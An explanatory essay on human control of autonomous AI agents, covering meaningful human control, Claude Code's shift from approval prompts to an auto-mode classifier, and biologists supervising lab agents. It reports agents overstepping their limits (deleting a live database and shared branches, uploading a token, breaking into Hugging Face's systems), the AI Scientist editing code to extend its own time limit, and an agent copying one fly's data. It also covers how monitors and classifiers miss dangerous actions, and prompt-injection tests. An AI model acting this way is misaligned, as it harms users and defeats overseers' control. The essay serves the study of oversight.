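# Keeping human control of autonomous AI systems while companies compete

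## What human control of an AI agent means, and how competition bears on it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser, files or code to pursue a goal over many steps, without instructions for each step. Organisations use agents to write software, look for security flaws, sort letters and serve customers. The companies that build agents compete on how much of this work their agents finish unattended. Human control of an AI agent means people's ability to decide what it may do, notice when it goes wrong, and correct or stop it. Much of the vocabulary used to discuss human control comes from an older dispute over autonomous weapons.

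Definitions of an AI agent differ in their details. The OECD compared existing definitions in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), and a companion article, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, distinguishes two terms that people often use interchangeably. AI agents perceive and act on their surroundings with some autonomy and use tools to reach specific goals. "Agentic AI" generally means several agents that split a complex task among themselves and run for long periods with little supervision.

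A chatbot answers a prompt and waits for the next one. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* (Project Ploughshares, 2025) contrasts a chat tool that might suggest the best time to visit Italy with an agent that would book the flights, reserve the hotel and adjust the itinerary. The management scholar Ethan Mollick observes in *Agency and Agents* (2026) that until recently a person generally had to choose the work, even when an AI system could do hours of it, but that this is no longer always true. Agents are harder to control because a bad step may have taken effect before anyone reads about it, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until somebody follows it.

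An office manager might tell an agent to tidy the company's shared files by deleting duplicates, sorting documents by client and archiving whatever nobody uses any more. Before the work starts, she can name the folders the agent may open, withhold permission to delete, and make a backup. During the work, she can intervene if the software pauses for her approval before each deletion, or lists its actions on a screen with a stop button. Afterwards, she can read the log, compare the result with the backup and put files back. How much she can repair afterwards depends on what the agent had permission to do. She can easily move a misfiled invoice, but she can't use the log to recover a deleted file that had no backup. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database without authorisation while the team had frozen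 all code changes.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given step until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody is watching or able to intervene, so people learn of the results later, if at all. The same job can mix these arrangements. The office manager may be in the loop for deletions, on the loop while the agent moves documents, and out of the loop while it corrects file names. Autonomy therefore comes in degrees, and *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) sets them out on a numbered scale.

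How often a person needs to step in depends on how reliable the individual steps are. Li and colleagues suppose that each step is right with probability at least p, provided that all the earlier ones were right. A run of L steps is then entirely right with probability at least p^L. If a designer wants that figure to stay at or above some target τ, the checks can lie at most

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

steps apart, where the brackets mean rounding down. For an agent that gets 95% of its steps right and a target of only 50%, the answer is 13 steps, so a job of a hundred steps needs eight checks. Raise the target to 90% and the agent can take just two steps between checks. The formula gives no credit for mistakes that an agent repairs later in the run, so it errs towards too many checks. Even so, it makes plain why close supervision of a long task soon eats up the time that the agent was supposed to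 save.

The person checking an agent's work also needs something to check its record against. Li and colleagues prove that if two runs can leave identical records when only one has drifted from the goal, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both correctly. Suppose the log of the tidying job contains the entry "duplicate contract removed". The entry would be the same whether the two copies matched or only the deleted one had the client's signature. The manager has to open the backup to find out, and a second program reading the same log would not help her.

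### Meaningful human control

So a person can approve a step without having much control over it. Diplomats and campaigners first met this problem with weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems by the campaign organisation Article 36. By 2014 the phrase had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The principle was that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so be morally responsible for them. Many states could agree to that, partly because nobody had settled what it required. Project Ploughshares asks whether control is meaningful if a person supervises a fleet of drones but cannot intervene in real time, or approves a target that a neural network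 has picked for reasons the person cannot understand. Liu and Xu find that the term still has no universally accepted definition, although writers now apply it to AI of every kind, from medical diagnosis to driverless cars.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), gives the most developed account of human control. It first explains why having a person in the loop is not enough. That person may be able to influence only the least important parts of the process, or may have too little information to do more than press a button when a light comes on. Even someone with real causal influence may misjudge what the system can do. The paper then draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the process that led them to it responds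 to reasons and is their own. When a machine is part of how people decide and act, the paper applies both conditions to the person and the machine together.

The demand for responsiveness becomes a condition called tracking, which requires a system under meaningful human control to demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between a person and the final effect. The system must be one that would have behaved differently if the facts or the reasons had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake. It had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

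The tidying agent can fail in this way. Suppose it archives or deletes every file that nobody has opened for two years. In a folder of old drafts, it does what the manager would have done. But it would do the same to a signed lease, which people also leave unopened for years, because its rule doesn't consider whether a file is still useful, which was her reason for tidying. The relevant reasons also include those of the legislators who made companies keep tax records. The remedy can lie outside the agent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a city can keep a limited driverless car under control by giving it a separate lane, and an office can do much the same by letting the agent work on a copy of the files.

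Their other condition, tracing, concerns people. Among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, at least one person must be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and the same person must be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. For example, the engineers who built the tidying agent may know that it confuses clients with similar names but assume that each customer will check. The manager may accept that the files are her responsibility but believe that the agent never makes that mistake. No one then satisfies the tracing condition, even though all the necessary knowledge exists and nobody means any harm, and her clicking "approve" does not change this. She ought to have tried the agent on a few folders first, and the engineers ought to have made such a trial easy. Tracing is meant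 to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the damage, not just that there is someone to blame.

On this account, people can control a system without approving each of its actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree with critics of autonomous weapons who insist on a human decision shortly before every attack. The account also allows that a system can do wrong while under meaningful human control, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war. It does not specify whose reasons count as relevant, and a company, its staff and its customers may well disagree about that.

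For agents at work, human control needs a more practical definition: a responsible person can see what the system is doing and has the knowledge, power and time to change it, not only formal authority over it. Power and time are especially important because agents act fast and may not stop when told. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes loss of control as a situation in which people have no dependable way to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or halt it. An agent that kept deleting after the manager had changed her mind would also fail the tracking condition, because its behaviour would not have changed with her reasons.

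### Who has control, and over what

Discussions of "human control" often fail to distinguish between control by users, developers and society. The user picks the task, grants permissions and can stop the run. The developer trains the model, chooses the default settings, monitors its behaviour across many customers and can withdraw it. Society acts through legislatures, regulators and courts, which can forbid a use, require tests or make someone pay for damage. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* also assigns separate responsibilities to the parties in an agent's life cycle.

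Any of these can hold while another fails. If the office manager directs every deletion herself to destroy evidence that a court has told the company to keep, the user's control is complete but society's has failed. In the summer of 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No customer had set the task or could have stopped it, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. The UN panel treated the breach largely as evidence about how developers train agents. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that this presents a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and pushes legal liability aside. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, since the panel also named neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But it affects who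 is expected to act, because developers would have to improve training, while courts and legislatures would have to impose liability.

Human autonomy, people's ability to set their own goals and make their own judgments, is distinct from control, and reliance on AI can weaken it even when people keep formal control. In *The autonomy paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026), technology executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist and a credit officer with a risk score. Each makes the final decision, but the system has already determined which options they see first and which they never see. Similarly, the office manager might be able to stop her agent at any moment and yet, after a year of accepting its categories, have no view of her own on how the files should be arranged. She could also lose control while keeping her autonomy, if she still had firm opinions but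 the agent ignored the stop button.

### How competition can weaken control, or strengthen it

An agent that asks for permission forty times in an afternoon saves its buyer less time than one that asks twice, so removing most of the questions makes the product easier to sell. Some of the trade press already expects companies to succeed this way. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Agentic AI Breaks Out of the Sandbox* (2026), which draws on a survey of 60 chief product officers at large American firms, predicts that the winners will trust their models enough to "take their hands off the wheel". Another PYMNTS article (2026) reports that nearly a third of technology firms are prepared to give agents full rights to act across their functions. In both cases, a small group of executives said what they were willing to do, which is weak evidence of what their firms allow in practice.

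Safeguards also take time and computing power. A second model that reads every step of the first uses capacity that could serve customers, and testing before release delays the release. The need for human review grows with the volume of work. Li and colleagues cite Google's figure that AI now generates 75% of the company's new code, all of which engineers are supposed to approve, and they judge that verification is already falling behind output. A company that cuts back its checks saves money immediately, while the harm it risks is uncertain and may fall on others.

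Developers also fear losing their place to rivals. If one holds an agent back for another three months of testing, its customers may build their work around a competitor's agent. Economists have formally modelled this problem as a race. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) compares the present with the age of steam, when factory owners said that machines were changing too fast for any rules to stay current. Boilers still often exploded and killed people in the first years of the twentieth century. The paper also discusses social media, and argues that in both cases those who moved first took the benefits while people with little say suffered the harm. Two cases chosen for their likeness to AI are weak evidence of how AI will turn out, but they involve the same incentive to move first.

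The firms that buy agents feel the pressure too. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, a report by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG based on interviews and a survey of more than 2,000 people, found that agents are spreading faster than leaders can assign decision rights. BCG sells advice on the subject, but if the finding is right, many companies are running agents before deciding who is responsible for them, which is a failure of tracing.

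Competition can also favour control, because buyers will not give important work to an agent they do not trust. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) calls the gap between what agents can do and what organisations authorise them to do the central challenge to large-scale adoption. A developer that closes this gap with narrow permissions, readable logs and a dependable way to undo mistakes stands to win important work for its agents. The cloud software company Salesforce makes a similar case for openness about risks in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, though it sells agents and so has a commercial interest in making that case.

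Organisations' reports of their own practice fit this more hopeful account better than the surveys of enthusiasm do. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) draws on interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries. None of the organisations reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. They used agents mainly where they could check the outcome and where errors were limited or reversible, and many required human approval at set points. The evidence on how thoroughly firms examine the risks is less reassuring. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) covers 31 organisations that had reported under a framework begun by the G7 countries. Of the 26 that build or deploy agents, 20 described specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight described assessments that included the tools, data and connected systems as well as the model.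 Both studies rely on self-reports, and organisations that volunteer for such exercises are probably more careful than most.

Whether customers will pay for a safeguard depends largely on who suffers when control fails and whether they can see the safeguard. The office manager will pay for an undo button because the lost files would be hers and she can try the button before she buys. She has far less reason to pay extra for a secure test environment at the developer's premises, because she cannot inspect it and its failure would hurt a stranger. Customers can therefore be expected to reward the user's control over an agent more reliably than the developer's control over models still in testing. Outsiders such as Hugging Face are not buying the product, so they cannot put pressure on the developer by refusing to buy it.

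## Claude Code: asking users to approve each action

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands on the developer's computer until it has finished. At first, it asked by default for the user's approval before every file write and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). By November 2026, ordinary sessions no longer showed these prompts by default, and a second AI model reviewed the riskier actions instead of the user.

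The prompts let developers read a harmful command and refuse it before it ran. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's log in which the model was trying to help but went further than the user intended. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project's code) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database.

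A long task can produce hundreds of approval prompts, so a developer can't start the job and walk away. To avoid this, users could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated area that keeps mistakes from reaching the rest of the machine, but they then had to configure each new capability by hand. They could also write rules that approved certain commands in advance, or turn the prompts off with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` setting.

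### How people answered the prompts

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are routine. If one in a thousand were dangerous, an attentive developer would still approve 99.9% of them. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent submitted before starting work. People may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the two figures aren't fully comparable, but users were evidently reading the plans.

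A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with approval prompts turned off. About 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules approving some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that occurs when a person has to approve many actions, most of them harmless. It probably isn't unique to Claude Code, because other products ask for approval in the same way. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 systems that pause for approval and found that most ask about single commands or calls. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them.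 In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had displayed a command without making clear what it would do to the files (some cases involved both).

Developers report the same habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people tend to overstate their own diligence. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

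The problem extends to careful programmers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and compared how they checked an agent's code with how they checked its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference too small to be reliable. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice, were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for how much each person used agents. However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of what has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. A diff gives the reviewer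 something definite to check, which a bare command often doesn't.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in (being "on the loop").

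That interpretation is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence that people catch dangerous actions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more steering. Users can interrupt a bad plan partway through, but a deletion may finish before they read about it in the output.

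Anthropic concluded from these figures that governments should not require a person to approve every action, since such a rule would slow work down without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic gains commercially from agents that need fewer interruptions, but the independent surveys support its point that requiring people to click "approve" does not ensure that they think about what they are approving.

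### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. It presented the mode as a safer alternative to turning off approval prompts and advised people to use it in isolated environments. Auto mode became generally available on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on the technology site 9to5Mac. In late October Anthropic began extending the default to most of its Claude apps. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the product on 12 November, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Runs launched by other programs and sessions set up for American health-privacy rules still start in manual mode.

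In auto mode, a model called a classifier decides which actions to allow or block. Routine actions, such as reading a project file, skip this check. For other actions, a fast first stage gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking, though most actions pass. If it flags an action, a second stage examines the action at greater length and may clear it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that it cannot sway the classifier towards approval.

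The classifier has to determine what an action would really do, whether it falls under one of more than twenty kinds of blocked behaviour, and whether the user authorised it. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", and the agent prepares to delete branches on a server that colleagues share. Anthropic says the classifier should block this action. The deletion would be hard to undo, and the developer may have meant only the copies on her own machine. After the block, the agent looks for a safer way to finish the task, usually without interrupting her.

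When the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for manual approval. Approving the prompted action restarts auto mode. Users can't change these thresholds, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. In an unattended run, there is no one to prompt. Anthropic's March article described ending such a run at the limit, but according to the later documentation, the agent continues without the blocked action. The action still doesn't happen, but nobody learns at that moment that the agent keeps attempting things it shouldn't.

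### Comparing people with the classifier

To justify the new default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The displayed command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

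The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

Auto mode also blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers refused, along with 800 that a tester had approved. If each command had needed approval from both a tester and auto mode, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode stopped by itself. Keeping one of these testers as a second check would therefore have added very little.

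Anthropic had already tried the classifier on 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in its employees' real sessions. It missed about nine of them (17%), though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. On 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' work, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

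Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A person who catches 13.6% of the dangerous actions will stop 1.4 on average. A classifier that catches 83% will stop about 8.3, but if it wrongly blocks 0.4% of the other 9,990, it will also block about 40 harmless actions. The rates come from different tests, one using staged commands and the other real ones, so the example shows only the rough scale and doesn't predict results in any particular office.

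By adding the second stage, Anthropic decided on users' behalf how much risk to accept. Used alone, the first stage missed only 6.6% of the dangerous cases, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions. In the example, it would stop about 9.3 of the 10 dangerous actions and raise some 850 false alarms. Adding the second stage lets through one more dangerous action but avoids about 800 of those false alarms. That may well be the safer choice in practice, if 850 false alarms would send users back to the setting that checks nothing.

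Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

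### How far the comparison holds

These results support the new default in a product Anthropic sells. That alone doesn't make them wrong, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide to be chance. A more important doubt is whether the human figure applies to real work. The testers worked on somebody else's project in an artificial environment, where a bad command could not destroy a week of their work or embarrass them in front of colleagues. People may take more care over their own live database. The decline over a session also has another possible explanation, which is that the testers who got through 50 prompts were faster clickers from the start.

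Careful reviewers almost certainly do better than 13.6%. Anthropic learned of some of its 52 real cases because an employee had refused the action. In March it acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who manually checks every action with care, and it recommended the feature mainly for people who were otherwise skipping the prompts. Five months later it made auto mode the default for new users too, some of whom might have turned out to be careful. The argument for this is that few people stay careful for long. The decline in the experiment fits that argument, as does Salerno and colleagues' finding that a third of practitioners said their attention had slipped.

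In May and June people had to opt in to auto mode, and those who did may have had different projects or better backups than those who kept the prompts. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison could be biased in either direction if the safety systems flagged one group's work more readily than the other's.

An independent experiment found a higher figure for human review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of this overreach. Nearly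 all of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would hardly mind. If that action is excluded, they blocked about two thirds.

Three differences could explain the gap between 60% and 13.6%. Yan described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, whereas a developer often sees only a command. Participants answered 18 prompts, not hundreds. More than a third of the actions were overreach, which often reminded people that refusing was sometimes right, while Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. This last difference probably makes Anthropic's figure the better guide to everyday coding, where dangerous commands are rare. The first two suggest that fewer, clearer prompts would restore some of the attention that people have lost.

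In another group in Yan's experiment, a model checked the actions first and flagged doubtful ones for the participant to review. It flagged all seven cases of overreach, along with three actions that the task required. People then approved 46% of the overreach. If the model had blocked every action it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but the assistant would have failed to do three of its eleven legitimate jobs. Claude Code's auto mode blocks first and turns to the user later. This avoids the mistakes people make when reviewing flagged actions, but it makes the classifier's own mistakes matter more.

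Auto mode makes more of those mistakes when a request is vague. In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues carried out the first independent evaluation of auto mode, published as *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits of the agent's authority were not, and these led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. At that rate it would stop about two of the ten dangerous actions in the earlier example, hardly more than the paid testers did. They stress that their tasks were deliberately ambiguous and that the result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. They didn't measure how people would have done on the same tasks, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. But developers do give vague instructions, so a user who relies on auto mode has good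 reason to state where the agent must stop.

Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the system. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again on others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Because the second set was hidden, prior exposure to the same attacks can't explain the improvement.

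Willison (2026), a developer who writes widely read commentary on coding agents, accepted that people can't safely keep clicking "OK" every few steps and that auto mode is better. But he pointed out that a classifier that catches 89% of harmful commands still lets 11% through, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to attack. He prefers to keep agents away from any data or tools they could use to do harm, so that less depends on catching each bad command.

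### Safety and speed in the same advertisement

Anthropic announced the new default as an improvement in both safety and output. It reported that users at business customers that had adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests (packages of proposed code changes). This may partly reflect who adopted it, since the busiest developers have the most to gain from fewer interruptions. The customers Anthropic cites were interested in longer unattended work. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight and has finished code ready for review by morning. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because the prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

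Competition for speed produced a safeguard that many users would otherwise have lacked. A developer who has turned off all approval prompts gains protection by moving to auto mode and loses little time. In August Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for the extra computing that the classifier uses, which removed one more reason to avoid auto mode. But users who did read the prompts give up some protection for speed when they switch.

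The announcement compared Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's rival coding agent. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping an agent will obey them. The company ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex's automatic review.

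The comparison is a weaker advertisement for auto mode than it looks. With every permission check off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models themselves provided nearly all the resistance and auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. Codex's review, by contrast, cut successful attacks by more than two thirds, from 19.03% to 5.83%. The test left out the protections that each company builds into its own browser tools, and OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer the week before Anthropic published. Still, a company that advertises its resistance to attack gives its rival a reason to improve, and the figures give customers information they rarely get about safeguards they can't inspect.

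### Control after delegation

A user in auto mode formally keeps considerable power. She can return to manual approval with a keystroke, stop the agent, or write a rule that forces a prompt before particular commands. An employer can disable auto mode for the whole organisation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control are that a system's behaviour tracks the user's reasons and can be traced to somebody who understands the system. A reflexive click meets neither condition, so the old prompts are a poor standard for judging delegation.

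Auto mode can reflect the user's reasons only as far as she has stated them. If she tells the agent not to publish her code until she has looked at it, the classifier will block attempts to publish, even where its ordinary rules would allow them. But Anthropic warns that such a limit can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation and drops the message that contained it. The user therefore needs to know that a rule written into the settings lasts, while an instruction given in conversation may not, even though both feel like giving an order.

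When auto mode is the default, it is less certain that a developer understands it well enough. Claude Code displays a notice the first time it starts one of her sessions in auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and it states in its documentation that auto mode does not guarantee safety. A developer who has read that advice and switches to manual approval before working on the customer database has delegated sensibly, but one who dismissed the notice may assume that the software will switch to manual approval for her.

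Users also can't rely on their own sense of being in control. Participants in Yan's experiment reported high control under all three designs, including one in which they set rules beforehand and blocked only about 40% of the overreach. People seem to value having the final say even when they make little use of it. When participants could allow or forbid whole categories of action in advance, they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and they mostly said yes when asked.

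Delegation also gives the user fewer occasions to think. In its February study, Anthropic described the agent's own questions as an important kind of oversight and found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Auto mode, according to its documentation, nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask for clarification. Designers can try to calculate when an agent should ask, but each question they remove leaves the user with one less chance to notice a misunderstanding. People who seldom review an agent's work may also gradually lose the skill.

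Some of the control that users give up passes to Anthropic, which writes the default list of blocked actions, sets the classifier's balance between misses and false alarms, and can turn auto mode off from its own servers. Anthropic can therefore correct a weakness for everyone at once, whereas no one could retrain every inattentive developer. But users who rely on the same classifier also share its blind spots, and they can't easily tell whether a later version has become more lenient.

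Users' behaviour suggests which decisions to leave with them. They reject plans far more often than commands, and in the survey by Wu and colleagues 65% wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code. In auto mode, a user can add a rule that requires a prompt for such changes and let the classifier handle the rest. A few well-chosen prompts should also cause less approval fatigue than several hundred indiscriminate ones. This arrangement works only while somebody is there to answer. An engineer who leaves an agent running overnight can't interrupt it, so her control depends on what she let it access beforehand and on whether she can undo what it did.

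## Scientists supervising AI agents in a biology laboratory

An agent can stay within its permissions, delete nothing and still get its work wrong. Noticing such errors takes knowledge of the work as well as attention. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, examines this problem in a computational biology laboratory. Passi and Singh observed a team of biologists and computer scientists who were testing whether coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, could do ordinary laboratory analysis in a way that scientists would accept.

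The team turned pieces of its own research into repeatable tasks, such as calculating a summary statistic or plotting the movements of fruit flies. It ran the agents under preset conditions, then examined their results, logs and failures. The team had two advantages over most users, because its job was to find mistakes and it could compare results with reference answers, which a scientist who gives an agent a new question doesn't have.

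Passi and Singh conclude that a supervisor needs knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. Knowledge means a realistic understanding of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. Observation means being able to see and interpret the intermediate steps as well as the result. Control includes limiting the agent's tools and data, and ruling out some ways of doing the job. Timely intervention means pausing, redirecting or undoing the work before errors compound. It depends on the other three, since a pause button is useless to a supervisor who can't tell when to press it. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving a usable account of what an agent has done, and the builders of the agents that Passi and Singh examined had concentrated on intervention and sometimes control.

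### Auditing, monitoring and steering

Auditing takes place after the agent has finished. In one task, the agent had to use recordings of fruit flies to compare their speed with an LED light on and off. The laboratory usually averages each fly's speed and then averages across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file with figures within the permitted margin of error, so the team at first believed it had succeeded. When the team reviewed the steps, it found that the agent had used one fly as a proxy for the whole group, in effect copying that fly's data. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

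Suppose five flies walk at 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 millimetres a second, an average of 8. An agent that copied the middle fly's data five times would also report an average of 8, but if it copied the fastest fly's data, it would report 12. Even when the average is correct, copying removes the differences between flies, which a scientist needs to judge whether an apparent effect of the light is just chance.

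Anyone who checked only the output would have approved this run. Someone who read the whole log but knew little about such experiments might have approved it too, since using a typical animal sounds like a reasonable shortcut. The team caught the error after the run. The delay did no harm in a test, but in a real study the figure might already have been in a published paper.

Auditing also takes longer when several agents work together. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to name the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a 7,230-word log, so checking their one-line answer would take about half an hour of reading. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but its explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

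Monitoring means checking the work while there is still time to change it. In Ryo's example, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). He first looks at a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. The agent then calculates the leg's speed, smooths the signal and applies a cutoff of 20, below which it counts the leg as on the ground. It must also match the labels to a second file that records when the fly is walking, because a fly also moves its legs when grooming.

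An error can get past even this check. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible, but the labels describe the wrong moments. A supervisor who didn't know that the two languages count differently could watch every command and still miss the mistake. Passi and Singh therefore want builders to display a few cues that matter to the method rather than everything the agent does. But the team did not watch its agents continuously, and the graph was Ryo's own check, not part of a monitoring system, so the episode is better evidence about what to look for than about whether people can keep up with an agent at work.

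Scientists steer the agent before it starts, through limits and instructions. The team argued about how much of the scientific method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code for reading the data. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt but used more tokens (the units of text that determine the cost). For a scientist who only wants the analysis done, the only drawback of including the solution is having to write it herself.

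Instructions are also weaker than limits that the agent can't alter. When Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist system, researchers set a time limit for experiments. Some experiments ran over, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The researchers knew what they wanted and could see what had happened, but they lacked control because the system could change the limit.

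These episodes come from a few settings and don't show how often agents fail or how often supervisors miss the failures. Ryo described the copied fly in October 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. Passi and Singh expect failures to become rarer but harder to catch, because people who seldom see failures stop looking for them.

### How supervision may wear down the supervisor

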